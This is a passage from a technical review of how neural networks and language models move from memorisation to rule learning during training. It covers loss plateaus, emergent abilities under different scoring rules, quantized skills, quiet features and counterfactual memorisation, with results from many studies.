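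A rising held-out loss and perfect recall of the training set are therefore both poor evidence that a model has learned nothing general. To test whether it has, researchers have to measure its accuracy on new questions.

### The plateau before a model can recall facts

Epoch boundaries cannot explain the jump in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with invented people, because the researchers generated a new biography each time a person came up. Each person had a name and six randomly chosen facts, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each kind of fact had 25 sentence patterns. For each person, the researchers used 20 of these patterns in training and kept the other five for testing.

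The main model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, went through three phases. It very quickly learned general statistics, for example that "is a native of" comes before one of 800 cities. Its loss then plateaued at the best value possible without knowing anything about individuals, which for birthplaces is ln 800, or about 6.7. Finally, it began to connect people with their facts, and accuracy climbed from near zero.

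For *N* people, the plateau ended after about

0.43 × *N*^0.81 updates.

That comes to roughly 1,090 updates for 16,000 people and 1,920 for 32,000. Doubling the number of people makes the plateau 2^0.81, or about 1.75, times as long, so each person has appeared about 12% fewer times by the end of it. The plateau would have doubled in length if the model had needed to see each person a fixed number of times. This small difference suggests that some of what the model learns during the plateau carries over from one person to another.

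Zucchet and colleagues looked for this shared ingredient in the model's attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the model has to combine the three parts of the name, use the full name to find the stored facts, and carry the birthplace to the end of the sentence. Early in training, attention does not link the end of the sentence to the name, so when the model gets the city wrong, training spreads the correction over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the place where the model needs to store the fact.

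They tested this explanation with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. Then they trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the checkpoints produced for the same text. The rest of the new model learned as usual. The new model generally learned faster with patterns from later checkpoints, and most of the improvement came from changes in the reference model during its plateau. With attention patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

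The exception was patterns from 500 or 1,000 updates into training, which were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model was attending more to phrases like "native of", which show that a city is coming, and less to the name.

The patched model was trained on the same biographies as the reference model, so seeing each person too few times cannot be the whole reason for the plateau. The borrowed attention patterns specified which words to draw on but did not contain the birthplaces, which the patched model still had to store.

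This makes the jump hard to classify. The facts can't be derived from one another, so the model has to memorise them, but the plateau ends once the model has acquired a general circuit for retrieving facts about anyone it has stored. The jump therefore marks a new skill, but that skill is recall, which doesn't help the model work out answers that were never in the training data. When Zucchet and colleagues asked about people who were not in the training data, the model gave confident wrong answers. It began doing so just as it started to learn facts about the people in the data.

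Further experiments support the idea that the circuit is reusable. A model that trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone stored more facts than one that trained on everyone from the start. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, its attention patterns barely changed, although learning the new facts quickly damaged its memory of the old ones. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data also shortened the plateau. The timing of the jump thus depends on the mix of data as well as on what the model has to learn.

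In a follow-up, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out mathematically why learning where to attend produces a plateau and then a jump. Their simplified model receives *T* inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, and only the last input matters. The model has to learn which input to use and how to transform it into the answer. Let *w* stand for progress on the transformation and *a* for the extra attention on the right input. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

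d*w*/d*t* = (1 + *a*)/(*T*√*d*)

d*a*/d*t* = *w*/(*T*√*d*)

At the start, *a* cannot grow because *w* is zero, and *w* grows slowly because the model spreads its attention over all *T* inputs. As *a* and *w* increase, each speeds up the other's growth, and the loss eventually drops sharply. In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to *T*. In a more realistic two-layer transformer, doubling *T* made the plateau about 74% longer. Repeating the relevant input within the text shortened the plateau in both cases.

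A model that solves this task has learned a rule, since it can transform inputs it has never seen. The biographies produce the same kind of curve as the simplified task, apparently for the same reason, even though the model learns to recall the biographies and learns a general method for the task. A plateau followed by a jump can show that something was holding learning back, but the curve alone doesn't show what the model learned once the obstacle was gone.

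### How memorisation builds up in language models

Researchers usually test larger models for memorisation by checking for verbatim recall. This is an all-or-nothing test, and several recent studies have found that much of the memorising happens before a model can pass it.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed this process in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints and training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorised passages separated from the loss on comparable passages within 256 updates for passages that were common in the training data and within 1,000 for rare ones, both in the first 1% of training. By 10,000 updates, the model predicted more than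 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages correctly, nearly twice the share for the comparison passages. But even halfway through training, it could recite slightly fewer than half of the memorised passages in full.

Eichin and colleagues place the main turning points at around 5,000 updates, when the loss flattens, and around 20,000, after which the model mostly retains what it has already memorised. Scores on a basic grammar test level off at about the first turning point. Memorising and general learning seem to develop together here, unlike in grokking, where one comes long before the other. This does not last throughout training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that the match between Pythia models' predictions and phrase frequencies in their training data peaks, while accuracy on science questions keeps improving.

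The early signs are strong enough to predict which passages a model will memorise. At 10,000 updates, a simple classifier that used only the loss classified 84.4% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding measures of how each update affected the passage raised accuracy to 90.6%. The test used only 128 passages, and Eichin and colleagues had to estimate the effects of updates from simulated ones, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

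The same order appears in fine-tuning. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, trained models with between 1.4 billion and 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples. After each epoch they measured partial recall, the percentage of four-, five- and six-token phrases from the true continuation that also appeared in the model's output. Passages that the model was about to recite in full usually already scored well above the rest. Much of the memorising also happened before held-out performance peaked, so stopping training at that peak is too late to prevent it. In a 12-billion-parameter model, stopping once average partial recall passed 20 cut the share of memorised examples from 21.8% to 9.8% but lowered task performance by about 8 points.

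Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, predicted before fine-tuning began which passages a model would memorise. They fine-tuned a model once on a million short passages, recorded which ones it could then recite, and trained a classifier to identify them from measurements of the original model. One of the most useful measurements was how far the loss on a passage fell after a single trial update on it. For Pythia-1.4B, the classifier gave a memorised passage a higher risk score than a non-memorised one 90.0% of the time for chatbot conversations and 99.9% for books.

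On a million new passages, the 1% with the highest scores included 97.9% of the book passages that the model went on to memorise, but only 7.2% of the conversations it memorised. Some of that difference was unavoidable, because the model memorised about 4% of the conversations, so the top 1% could have contained at most a quarter of the memorised ones. The predictions also helped reduce memorisation in another model of similar size. Removing the riskiest 10% of a set of computer code lowered the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%.

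Borkar and colleagues trained for only one epoch, but this does not establish that a single exposure is enough for verbatim recall, because the memorised passages usually had far more text in common with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages did. Among web pages about mathematics whose loss fell fastest after the trial update, the eight-token phrases in a memorised passage typically appeared about 4,700 times elsewhere in the data, compared with 35 times for a passage that the model did not memorise.

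### Checking whether a jump comes from memory

The number of updates per epoch is the number of examples divided by the batch size. If training loss repeatedly drops at multiples of that number, the cause is probably repetition. The obvious next test is to train for the same number of updates on fresh data, as Whitaker did. A smooth curve is weaker evidence that the model isn't memorising, because a learning rate that falls steadily throughout training can hide the staircase. A staircase is also unlikely to appear if different documents repeat at different times, as they can in a large collection of web text.

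Changes in performance after the repetition ends can provide another clue. In experiments with *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, researchers inserted passages and test questions into the training data 256 times each. Recall of the passages and accuracy on the questions both rose as the models trained on the copies, peaked after the last one, and then declined. Such a decline suggests memorisation but does not prove it, because the modular addition networks could also lose a general rule when training continued on a much smaller dataset.

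Comparison with unseen data is more direct, provided that the data really are unseen. *FictionalQA* gives a clear example. As models trained on invented documents, they learned to reproduce the endings exactly, but their success on invented documents outside the training set stayed near zero throughout. With ordinary text, deleting every exact copy of a passage from the training data does not make it new to the model. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers did this with 1,000 passages that a model could complete word for word, then trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant share of them. Many of the passages that such models can complete are software licences and other standard text, which a model can piece together from similar documents.

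The result of a held-out test also depends on what is new in it. After its jump, Zucchet and colleagues' model could recall facts in new wordings, so accuracy on a held-out set of reworded facts would have risen sharply, giving the impression that the model had learned a general method. Only questions about new people showed that the jump came from recall.

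## How scoring rules create jumps and averages hide them

Steady improvement can also look like a jump under exact match, a common scoring rule that gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a model writes a ten-digit answer, getting each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its expected exact-match score is *p*^10, and its answers contain 10(1 − *p*) wrong digits on average.

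| Chance of getting a digit right (*p*) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score (*p*^10) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong digits per answer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If per-digit accuracy *p* climbs steadily from 0.50 to 0.99, the number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, but the exact-match score stays below 6% for the first half of the climb and then rises steeply. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when *p* is 0.50, and more than 6 points when *p* is 0.95. A small test makes the early part look even flatter. At *p* = 0.50 the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

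### Whether the score creates the jump

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of score probably explains the cases reported until then. Loss per token tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, an answer of *n* tokens with an average loss of *L* has an exact-match score of roughly e^(−*nL*), which can rise sharply while *L* falls gradually.

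Both papers compare finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model. The same arithmetic also applies if *p* rises during training, but most of the evidence in the dispute comes from comparing model sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores jumped between the smaller and larger models. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and changes needed to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they could also detect that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

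Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. If a model is similarly unsure about most of the questions, many of its grades can go from 0 to 1 at about the same time, which makes its average grade jump. Google's LaMDA models appeared to jump on some BIG-Bench tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score.

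Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump deliberately by changing the scoring rule. In networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell gradually as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen threshold, the score rose abruptly. This shows that a scoring rule can be enough to produce a jump, but not that it produces every jump. They explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

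The formula is only approximate because errors within an answer are not independent. A missed carry, for example, can make several digits wrong at once. If *p* is 0.90 and all the wrong digits fall in the same answers, the exact-match score is 90% instead of the 35% the formula gives.

The smoother score is not always the better one. An account number with nine correct digits is useless to someone who needs all ten, so a jump in exact match can mark a real change in what a model is useful for, even if the model changed gradually. A smooth rise in *p* also doesn't show how the model gets its digits. It could be memorising more sums, refining a shortcut or learning to carry.

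### Jumps from learning the format of a test

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, the results of models trained from different random starting weights can fall into two separate clusters.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, smaller models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger ones improve sharply. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that the sharp improvement remained under the Brier score. They traced much of it to training on material that resembles the test, such as other multiple-choice questions, which they call training on the test task. Unlike contamination, this does not require the test questions themselves to be in the training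 data.

They compared 56 models, none of them yet tuned for chat, and described accuracy *A* with the formula

*A* = *r* + α max(0, log(*C*/*C*₀)) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, and *C*₀ is the amount at which scores begin to rise above chance. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples. The advantage shrank to about half a percentage point on both tests.

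Leaked questions could also have favoured newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined two more tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these without showing the model a list of options, taking whichever answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list from MMLU eliminated their lead on that test. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in both formats.

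Practice also made the jump occur with less training computation. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. After each model had practised on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell by a factor of 23, to about 5.6 × 10²⁰. In the Pythia family, this is the difference between a model with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

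The original MMLU jump was therefore real, but it largely reflected models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Many smaller models already had some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because hundreds of thousands of worked problems could teach mathematics as well as the test format. Even so, giving every model the same practice makes comparisons fairer, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends it as a default part of testing.

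Question format also affects when an ability seems to appear within a single training run. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model became competent at using facts to complete sentences and fill in blanks by 70,000 updates, to answer open questions by 85,000 and to answer multiple-choice questions by 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took until 868,000 updates, and verifying statements took longer still. A researcher who tested the model only with negated questions would date its knowledge about 800,000 updates too late.

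### Smooth curves made of many jumps

Averaging causes the opposite error. Imagine a test that draws equally on 100 skills. The loss on each skill's questions stays at 2 until the model acquires the skill, then drops at once to 0. If the model acquires one skill every 100 updates, the average loss goes

2.00, 1.98, 1.96, 1.94, …

and reaches zero after 10,000 updates. On a plot this looks like a straight line, although nothing the model learned was gradual. The average would jump only if the model acquired many of the skills together, or if one skill counted for a large part of the test.

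Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that language models learn in roughly this way. They use the term "quanta" for indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as facts or algorithms, that a network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks tend to learn those first. Quanta include memorised facts as well as rules, so under this model a jump need not mean that the network has learned a rule.

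Their model also explains why loss declines in such a regular way. Suppose the *k*th most useful quantum matters for a share of the data proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. After a network has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss that remains to be removed comes from all the later ones, and their shares add up to roughly *n*^−α. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it matters, then *n* grows as *S*^(1/(α+1)) over *S* updates. The removable loss therefore shrinks as

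*S*^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, ten times as many updates cut it roughly in half.

Michaud and colleagues built a task to match these assumptions. It combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task described earlier, each with its own three positions to check, and some versions appeared much more often than others. The network's loss on each version stayed nearly flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common version to the least common, and the overall loss fell smoothly.

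Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging blurs the jumps. With 64 parity tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. They also added difficulty to the theory, making the time to acquire a quantum proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. The network can therefore learn a rare skill early if it is a small extension of an existing one.

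Both experiments used tasks made of separate parts, so they show that an average can hide jumps, but not that this happens in language models. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell across several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in this second group depend on many quanta. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain both sudden and gradual curves.

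More direct evidence of sudden changes during training comes from Chang, Tu and Bergen's *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, which followed the loss on a million held-out tokens in five runs of a 124-million-parameter model. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. Random noise would not explain these changes, because they were consistent across runs that started from different random weights and shuffled the data differently.

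Sudden improvement on a token is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule, because it may only have picked up a common phrase. Early in training, the models' predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Looking at tokens separately does not help if one token needs several skills. In 347 + 285, getting the tens digit right requires both adding 4 and 8 and carrying the 1 from the units. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate such skills by splitting each token's loss further, according to how the weights moved.

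They treat a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so training traces a path through that space. At regular checkpoints they pick out directions in which the loss curves most strongly. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

(*b* · ∇*L*(*x*)) × (*b* · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor says how quickly the loss on *x* changes as the weights move along *b*, and the second says how far they moved that way. Adding up these changes over training gives each example a separate curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then group examples whose curves have a similar shape, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

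They tried this on a nine-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as units or hundreds, but not by whether they received a carry. At most 51% of the digits in any group received one, about what random grouping would give. After they split the loss by direction, the best group reached 97%. More than a third of the new groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, also had a jump after update 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened.

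The 97% is the result for the best group rather than a typical one, but it shows that the method can recover a skill that is not visible in the ordinary curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and found groups that shared a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows in advance which skills such a model should learn, and the researchers chose the labels after seeing the groups.

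A jump along one direction also may not be a jump in ability, because the model's answer depends on all its weights and movement in another direction can cancel the gain. The method requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Progress that does not lower the loss

Splitting a loss curve cannot reveal learning that has not yet affected the loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such learning in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a network of connected points. Across 18,544 training runs, no model went through its data more than once. On six of the tasks, the held-out loss of the best models barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell steeply. The loss curves of individual runs had the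 same shape. Exact-match scoring can't explain the jump, because it occurred in the loss itself, which Schaeffer and colleagues' argument assumes is smooth.

To see what the networks were doing on the plateau, Naidu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular value from a network's internal activity. The probes could already detect values that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carries in addition. The researchers call these quiet features.

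In binary addition, a network can compute the carry without lowering its loss. Each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two input bits in that column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that computes only the carry still has an even chance of getting the digit right, because the input bits are as likely to make the answer 0 as 1. Its loss on that digit stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, until it can combine the carry with both input bits.

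With other combinations, partial progress lowers the loss. In one of Minniti and colleagues' experiments, the network had to compute two bits and answer 0 only if both were 1. Guessing from the overall frequencies of the two answers gives a loss of 0.81 bits. A network that has learned one of the two bits is certain of the answer when that bit is 0 and has to guess when it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit. The researchers saw the loss on one task pause at about that level, then drop again when the network learned the other bit. Learning part of a skill therefore lowers the loss only if that part helps predict the answer without the rest.

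Naidu and colleagues also checked whether the networks used the quiet features. They erased the direction that a probe had used to read a feature and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing a random direction. Erasing the carry lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points in 16-bit addition and 75 points in 64-bit addition. Results were erratic for another feature, an input bit needed for the next digit. Erasing it had no effect at 16 bits but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 bits and 6 points at 64 bits.

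The carry clearly matters to a network that can add, but it is less certain that the finished network uses the version that formed on the plateau. After the jump, many quiet features became harder to detect with the probes, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been switching to other representations.

These hidden carries resemble the addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues found growing before held-out accuracy jumped. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, memorised answers were interfering with the new circuit. Naidu and colleagues never trained their networks on the same example twice, so a plateau can hide a developing rule even when the model has no memorised training answers to use.

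### Rules that arrive without a jump of their own

One small transformer learned to copy more abruptly than it learned any other skill. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained it on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", which means that *k* combined with *b* gives *i*. Each letter stood for an element of a group, a mathematical structure such as addition on a clock. The letters changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise the answers and had to work out each one from the other facts in the sequence.

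Todd and colleagues made separate tests for the methods that could produce an answer and ran them on checkpoints throughout training. The network first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group. Its loss then dropped sharply as it learned to copy an answer from an earlier statement of the same fact. Soon afterwards it could also copy from the reversed fact, using "ck = f" to answer "kc =".

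Two other skills improved more gradually after that. One was recognising the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If a sequence contains "dc = c", then *d* is the identity and "dp" must equal *p*. The network had already learned half of this method, favouring both letters in the question, so it scored about 50% on such questions before it learned to rule out the identity. The other skill was cancellation. If "xb = g", then *x* combined with any letter other than *b* cannot give *g*, and enough eliminations of this kind leave a single answer.

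Learning to copy lowered the average loss so much partly because, in sequences of 200 facts, the network could copy the answer to about 90% of the questions. Cancellation and the identity rule mattered for far fewer questions. Todd and colleagues also report that accuracy rose abruptly on all the questions where copying was impossible, taken together. The two skills were therefore gradual only by comparison with copying and when the researchers tested them separately.

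Copying is also a general procedure, since it works on sequences the network has never seen, but it only retrieves an answer already in the sequence. The identity rule and cancellation are more sophisticated because they derive new answers, yet their curves were less dramatic. The trained network was nearly perfect on groups it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the particular groups in its training data.

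A visible jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for rule learning. In the three-digit addition network, the jumps connected with carrying were not visible in the average loss. In the models trained on invented biographies, the visible jump came from recall.

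## Separating rule learning from memorisation with controlled data

Researchers often design the data so that memorising and rule learning produce different scores, because the shape of a curve cannot establish what a model has learned. The simplest design keeps some examples out of training. Other designs add material that a model can only memorise, or use a rule simple enough that researchers can calculate the best score it allows.

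### Held-out examples and near-duplicates

Developers usually make a held-out set by shuffling their data and setting part of it aside. With ordinary text, this often leaves examples in the training data that closely resemble the held-out ones.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of two nearly identical articles from a collection of online news. One was written for investors in Digital Realty Trust and describes newly trading options, including "one put and one call contract of particular interest". The other has almost the same wording, but the company is Abercrombie & Fitch and the dates and prices differ. If one article is in the training data and the other is held out, a model can predict most of the held-out article by repeating the one it has seen.

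One remedy is to hold out whole families of related examples. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) did this with an artificial language of 60 words, divided into six groups of ten (A, B, C, D, E and U). Each sentence has a five-word core, with one word from each of the groups A to E in that order, plus a U word at the beginning or the end. Each core appears in 20 different sentences. The researchers assigned whole cores to training or testing before they added the U words. If they had instead split the finished sentences at random, with five-sixths for training, a given test sentence would almost certainly have shared its core with a training sentence. The chance that all 19 other sentences with that core were also left out of training would have been (1/6)^19, or about one in 600 trillion.

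Even a clean split between training and test problems does not rule out shortcuts, such as adding columns without carrying. Liu and Lu (2026) make the same point about natural data in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. In such data, new examples share local patterns with old ones, so high test accuracy may reflect those patterns. Researchers have also used fresh arithmetic problems to study reinforcement learning. These problems prevent a model from copying memorised answers, but they need to include cases where a likely shortcut fails.

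### Counterfactual memorisation

Held-out accuracy describes a whole set of examples. For a single example, researchers can ask how much its presence in the training data mattered. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues call this counterfactual memorisation and define it for an example *x* as

mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*.

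Performance here is the share of a document's tokens that the model's top guess gets right. A score of 0.65 means that including the document in the training data raises that share by 65 percentage points.

The researchers trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For any document, roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. Training models with and without each document separately would have taken far too much compute. Even the shared method was demanding, because each model went through its quarter 60 times, and the 400 together processed as much text as 6,000 passes through the full collection. These models were small, with 112 million parameters, and repeating the experiment with a leading language model would take too much compute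 to be feasible.

A press report written in all capitals scored 0.65, a story about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and the two articles about options scored about 0.04. Models that had not seen one of the options articles had usually seen others like it, so leaving it out made little difference.

A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model learned a rule. A document also scores low if near-duplicates of it remain in the data, or if it is so difficult that even the models trained on it do badly. Researchers can identify the difficult documents by adding the two averages, because both are low for those documents. To tell whether a model learned a rule or relied on near-duplicates, they would have to remove all the similar documents at once.

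Averaged over all documents, counterfactual memorisation should roughly equal the gap between training and held-out accuracy. In the news collection, accuracy was 47.6% on training documents and 31.1% on new ones, a gap of about 16 points. The individual scores show which documents contribute to that gap, but they describe a training procedure's average behaviour over many runs. A developer who sees a jump in one expensive run needs a measurement that works within that run.

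### Random endings that a model can only memorise

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tracked memorisation during a single run by attaching a short random ending to every training answer. A model could learn a rule for the main part of the answer but could only memorise the ending.

The main task was the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare two DNA sequences. It fills in a table of scores, starting with 0 in the top left corner. Along the top row and down the left column, each entry is 5 lower than the one before. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers:

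- the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two DNA letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

If both sequences begin with A, the first of these entries is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. For sequences of five letters, the full table has 36 entries. In the work by So and colleagues, a small transformer's answer counted as correct only if it got all 36 right.

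After each training table they added four random bits, such as 0110. They drew the bits once for each example and kept them fixed throughout training. They then measured

- *A*_T, the training accuracy on the tables
- *A*_V, the validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on tables for held-out pairs of sequences
- *A*_R, the training accuracy on the random endings.

When *A*_V first began to rise from zero, the three were related by

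*A*_T ≈ *A*_V + *A*_R.

One would expect this if the model got some training tables from the rule and others from memory. A rule that gives the right table for some share of new inputs should work for about the same share of training inputs. *A*_R roughly indicates how much the model has memorised.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 training examples, *A*_V is 0.20 and *A*_R is 0.10. The rule should produce about 200 of the training tables and memory about 100, so *A*_T should be about 0.30. If *A*_T were 0.30 while *A*_V was still zero, *A*_R should also be about 0.30, and memorising would explain the rise in training accuracy.

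The sum counts an example twice when the model has memorised a table that it could also work out. If memorising a table and being able to work it out were independent, 20 of the 1,000 examples would be counted twice, and *A*_T would be 0.28. This error is small early on but grows. With *A*_V at 0.95 and *A*_R at 0.50, the sum is an impossible 1.45, while counting the overlap once gives 0.975. In So and colleagues' runs, *A*_T levelled off near 100% while the model was still memorising endings, so the relation holds only at the start of rule learning.

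With few training examples, *A*_T and *A*_R rose together while *A*_V stayed low, which points to memorising. With more examples, the model mastered the 36-entry tables before the four-bit endings. Memorising the longer item first would be odd, so the model was probably getting the tables from a rule. In these runs, unlike in grokking, rule learning started before memorising was complete.

The endings don't give an exact count of memorised tables, because four arbitrary bits may be easier or harder for a model to store than a table. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot explain a jump in an already trained model.

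### Why more data can slow rule learning

So and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000 and recorded how many updates the model needed to get 98% of held-out tables right. The model learned fastest with an intermediate number of examples, and adding more examples of the same rule slowed its learning.

The result depends on measuring training in updates. Each update used 160 examples, so the maximum of 50,000 updates meant 4,000 passes (epochs) through a set of 2,000 examples but only 80 through a set of 100,000. Measured in epochs, larger datasets needed less training. The averages also leave out runs that never reached 98%. Training curves usually show updates on the horizontal axis, though, so the effect can still move a jump to the right.

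Part of the slowdown may come from having more individual examples to fit, since the random endings also took longer to memorise as the dataset grew. In a simpler task called Rule 90, So and colleagues found another likely cause. The task starts with a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, with the two ends joined. In the next row, a cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. When the rows are random, knowing one neighbour alone doesn't help predict the result, just as knowing the carry alone did not help in binary addition.

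A small sample of rows will, by chance, contain a slight imbalance that makes one neighbour a little informative about a cell's next value. This imbalance shrinks as the sample grows. To test whether such imbalances affect learning, So and colleagues trained models on rows with 13 to 15 ones. In a row with 14 ones, a cell becomes 1 about 74% of the time (14 in 19) if its left neighbour is 0, but about 32% of the time (6 in 19) if its left neighbour is 1. With larger datasets, models trained on these rows needed far fewer updates to learn the rule, even though the test still used ordinary random rows. In a second experiment, models learned a training set of 2,000 examples more slowly when the chance imbalances were removed from the examples' first step.

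The same thing may happen in the DNA task, but that is a guess, because So and colleagues have not measured comparable hints there. The slowdown also depends on the task. Three-digit multiplication showed no slowdown with more data when the model wrote the product directly, but four-digit multiplication with the intermediate steps written out did. If two runs jump at different times, the later one may have had more varied data rather than a harder rule to learn.

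### The best score that a rule allows

Wang and colleagues used their artificial language to calculate how well a model could do if it knew the grammar perfectly but had no memory of which sentences it had seen. They call this the perfect-generalisation baseline.

They measured how many bits of information a sentence contains for the model, which is −log₂ *p* if the model gives the sentence probability *p*. A model that knows nothing spreads its probability evenly over 60 words at each of six positions, so every sentence contains

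6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

A model that knows the grammar has two possible places for the U word and ten possible words at each position:

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

The difference, which Wang and colleagues call the compression score, is 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits. A more negative score means that the model predicts the sentences better. The grammar makes no correct sentence more likely than another, so if training sentences score below −14.51 on average, the model must have memorised something about which sentences were in the training data. The loss of ln 800 was a similar baseline in the birthplace experiment.

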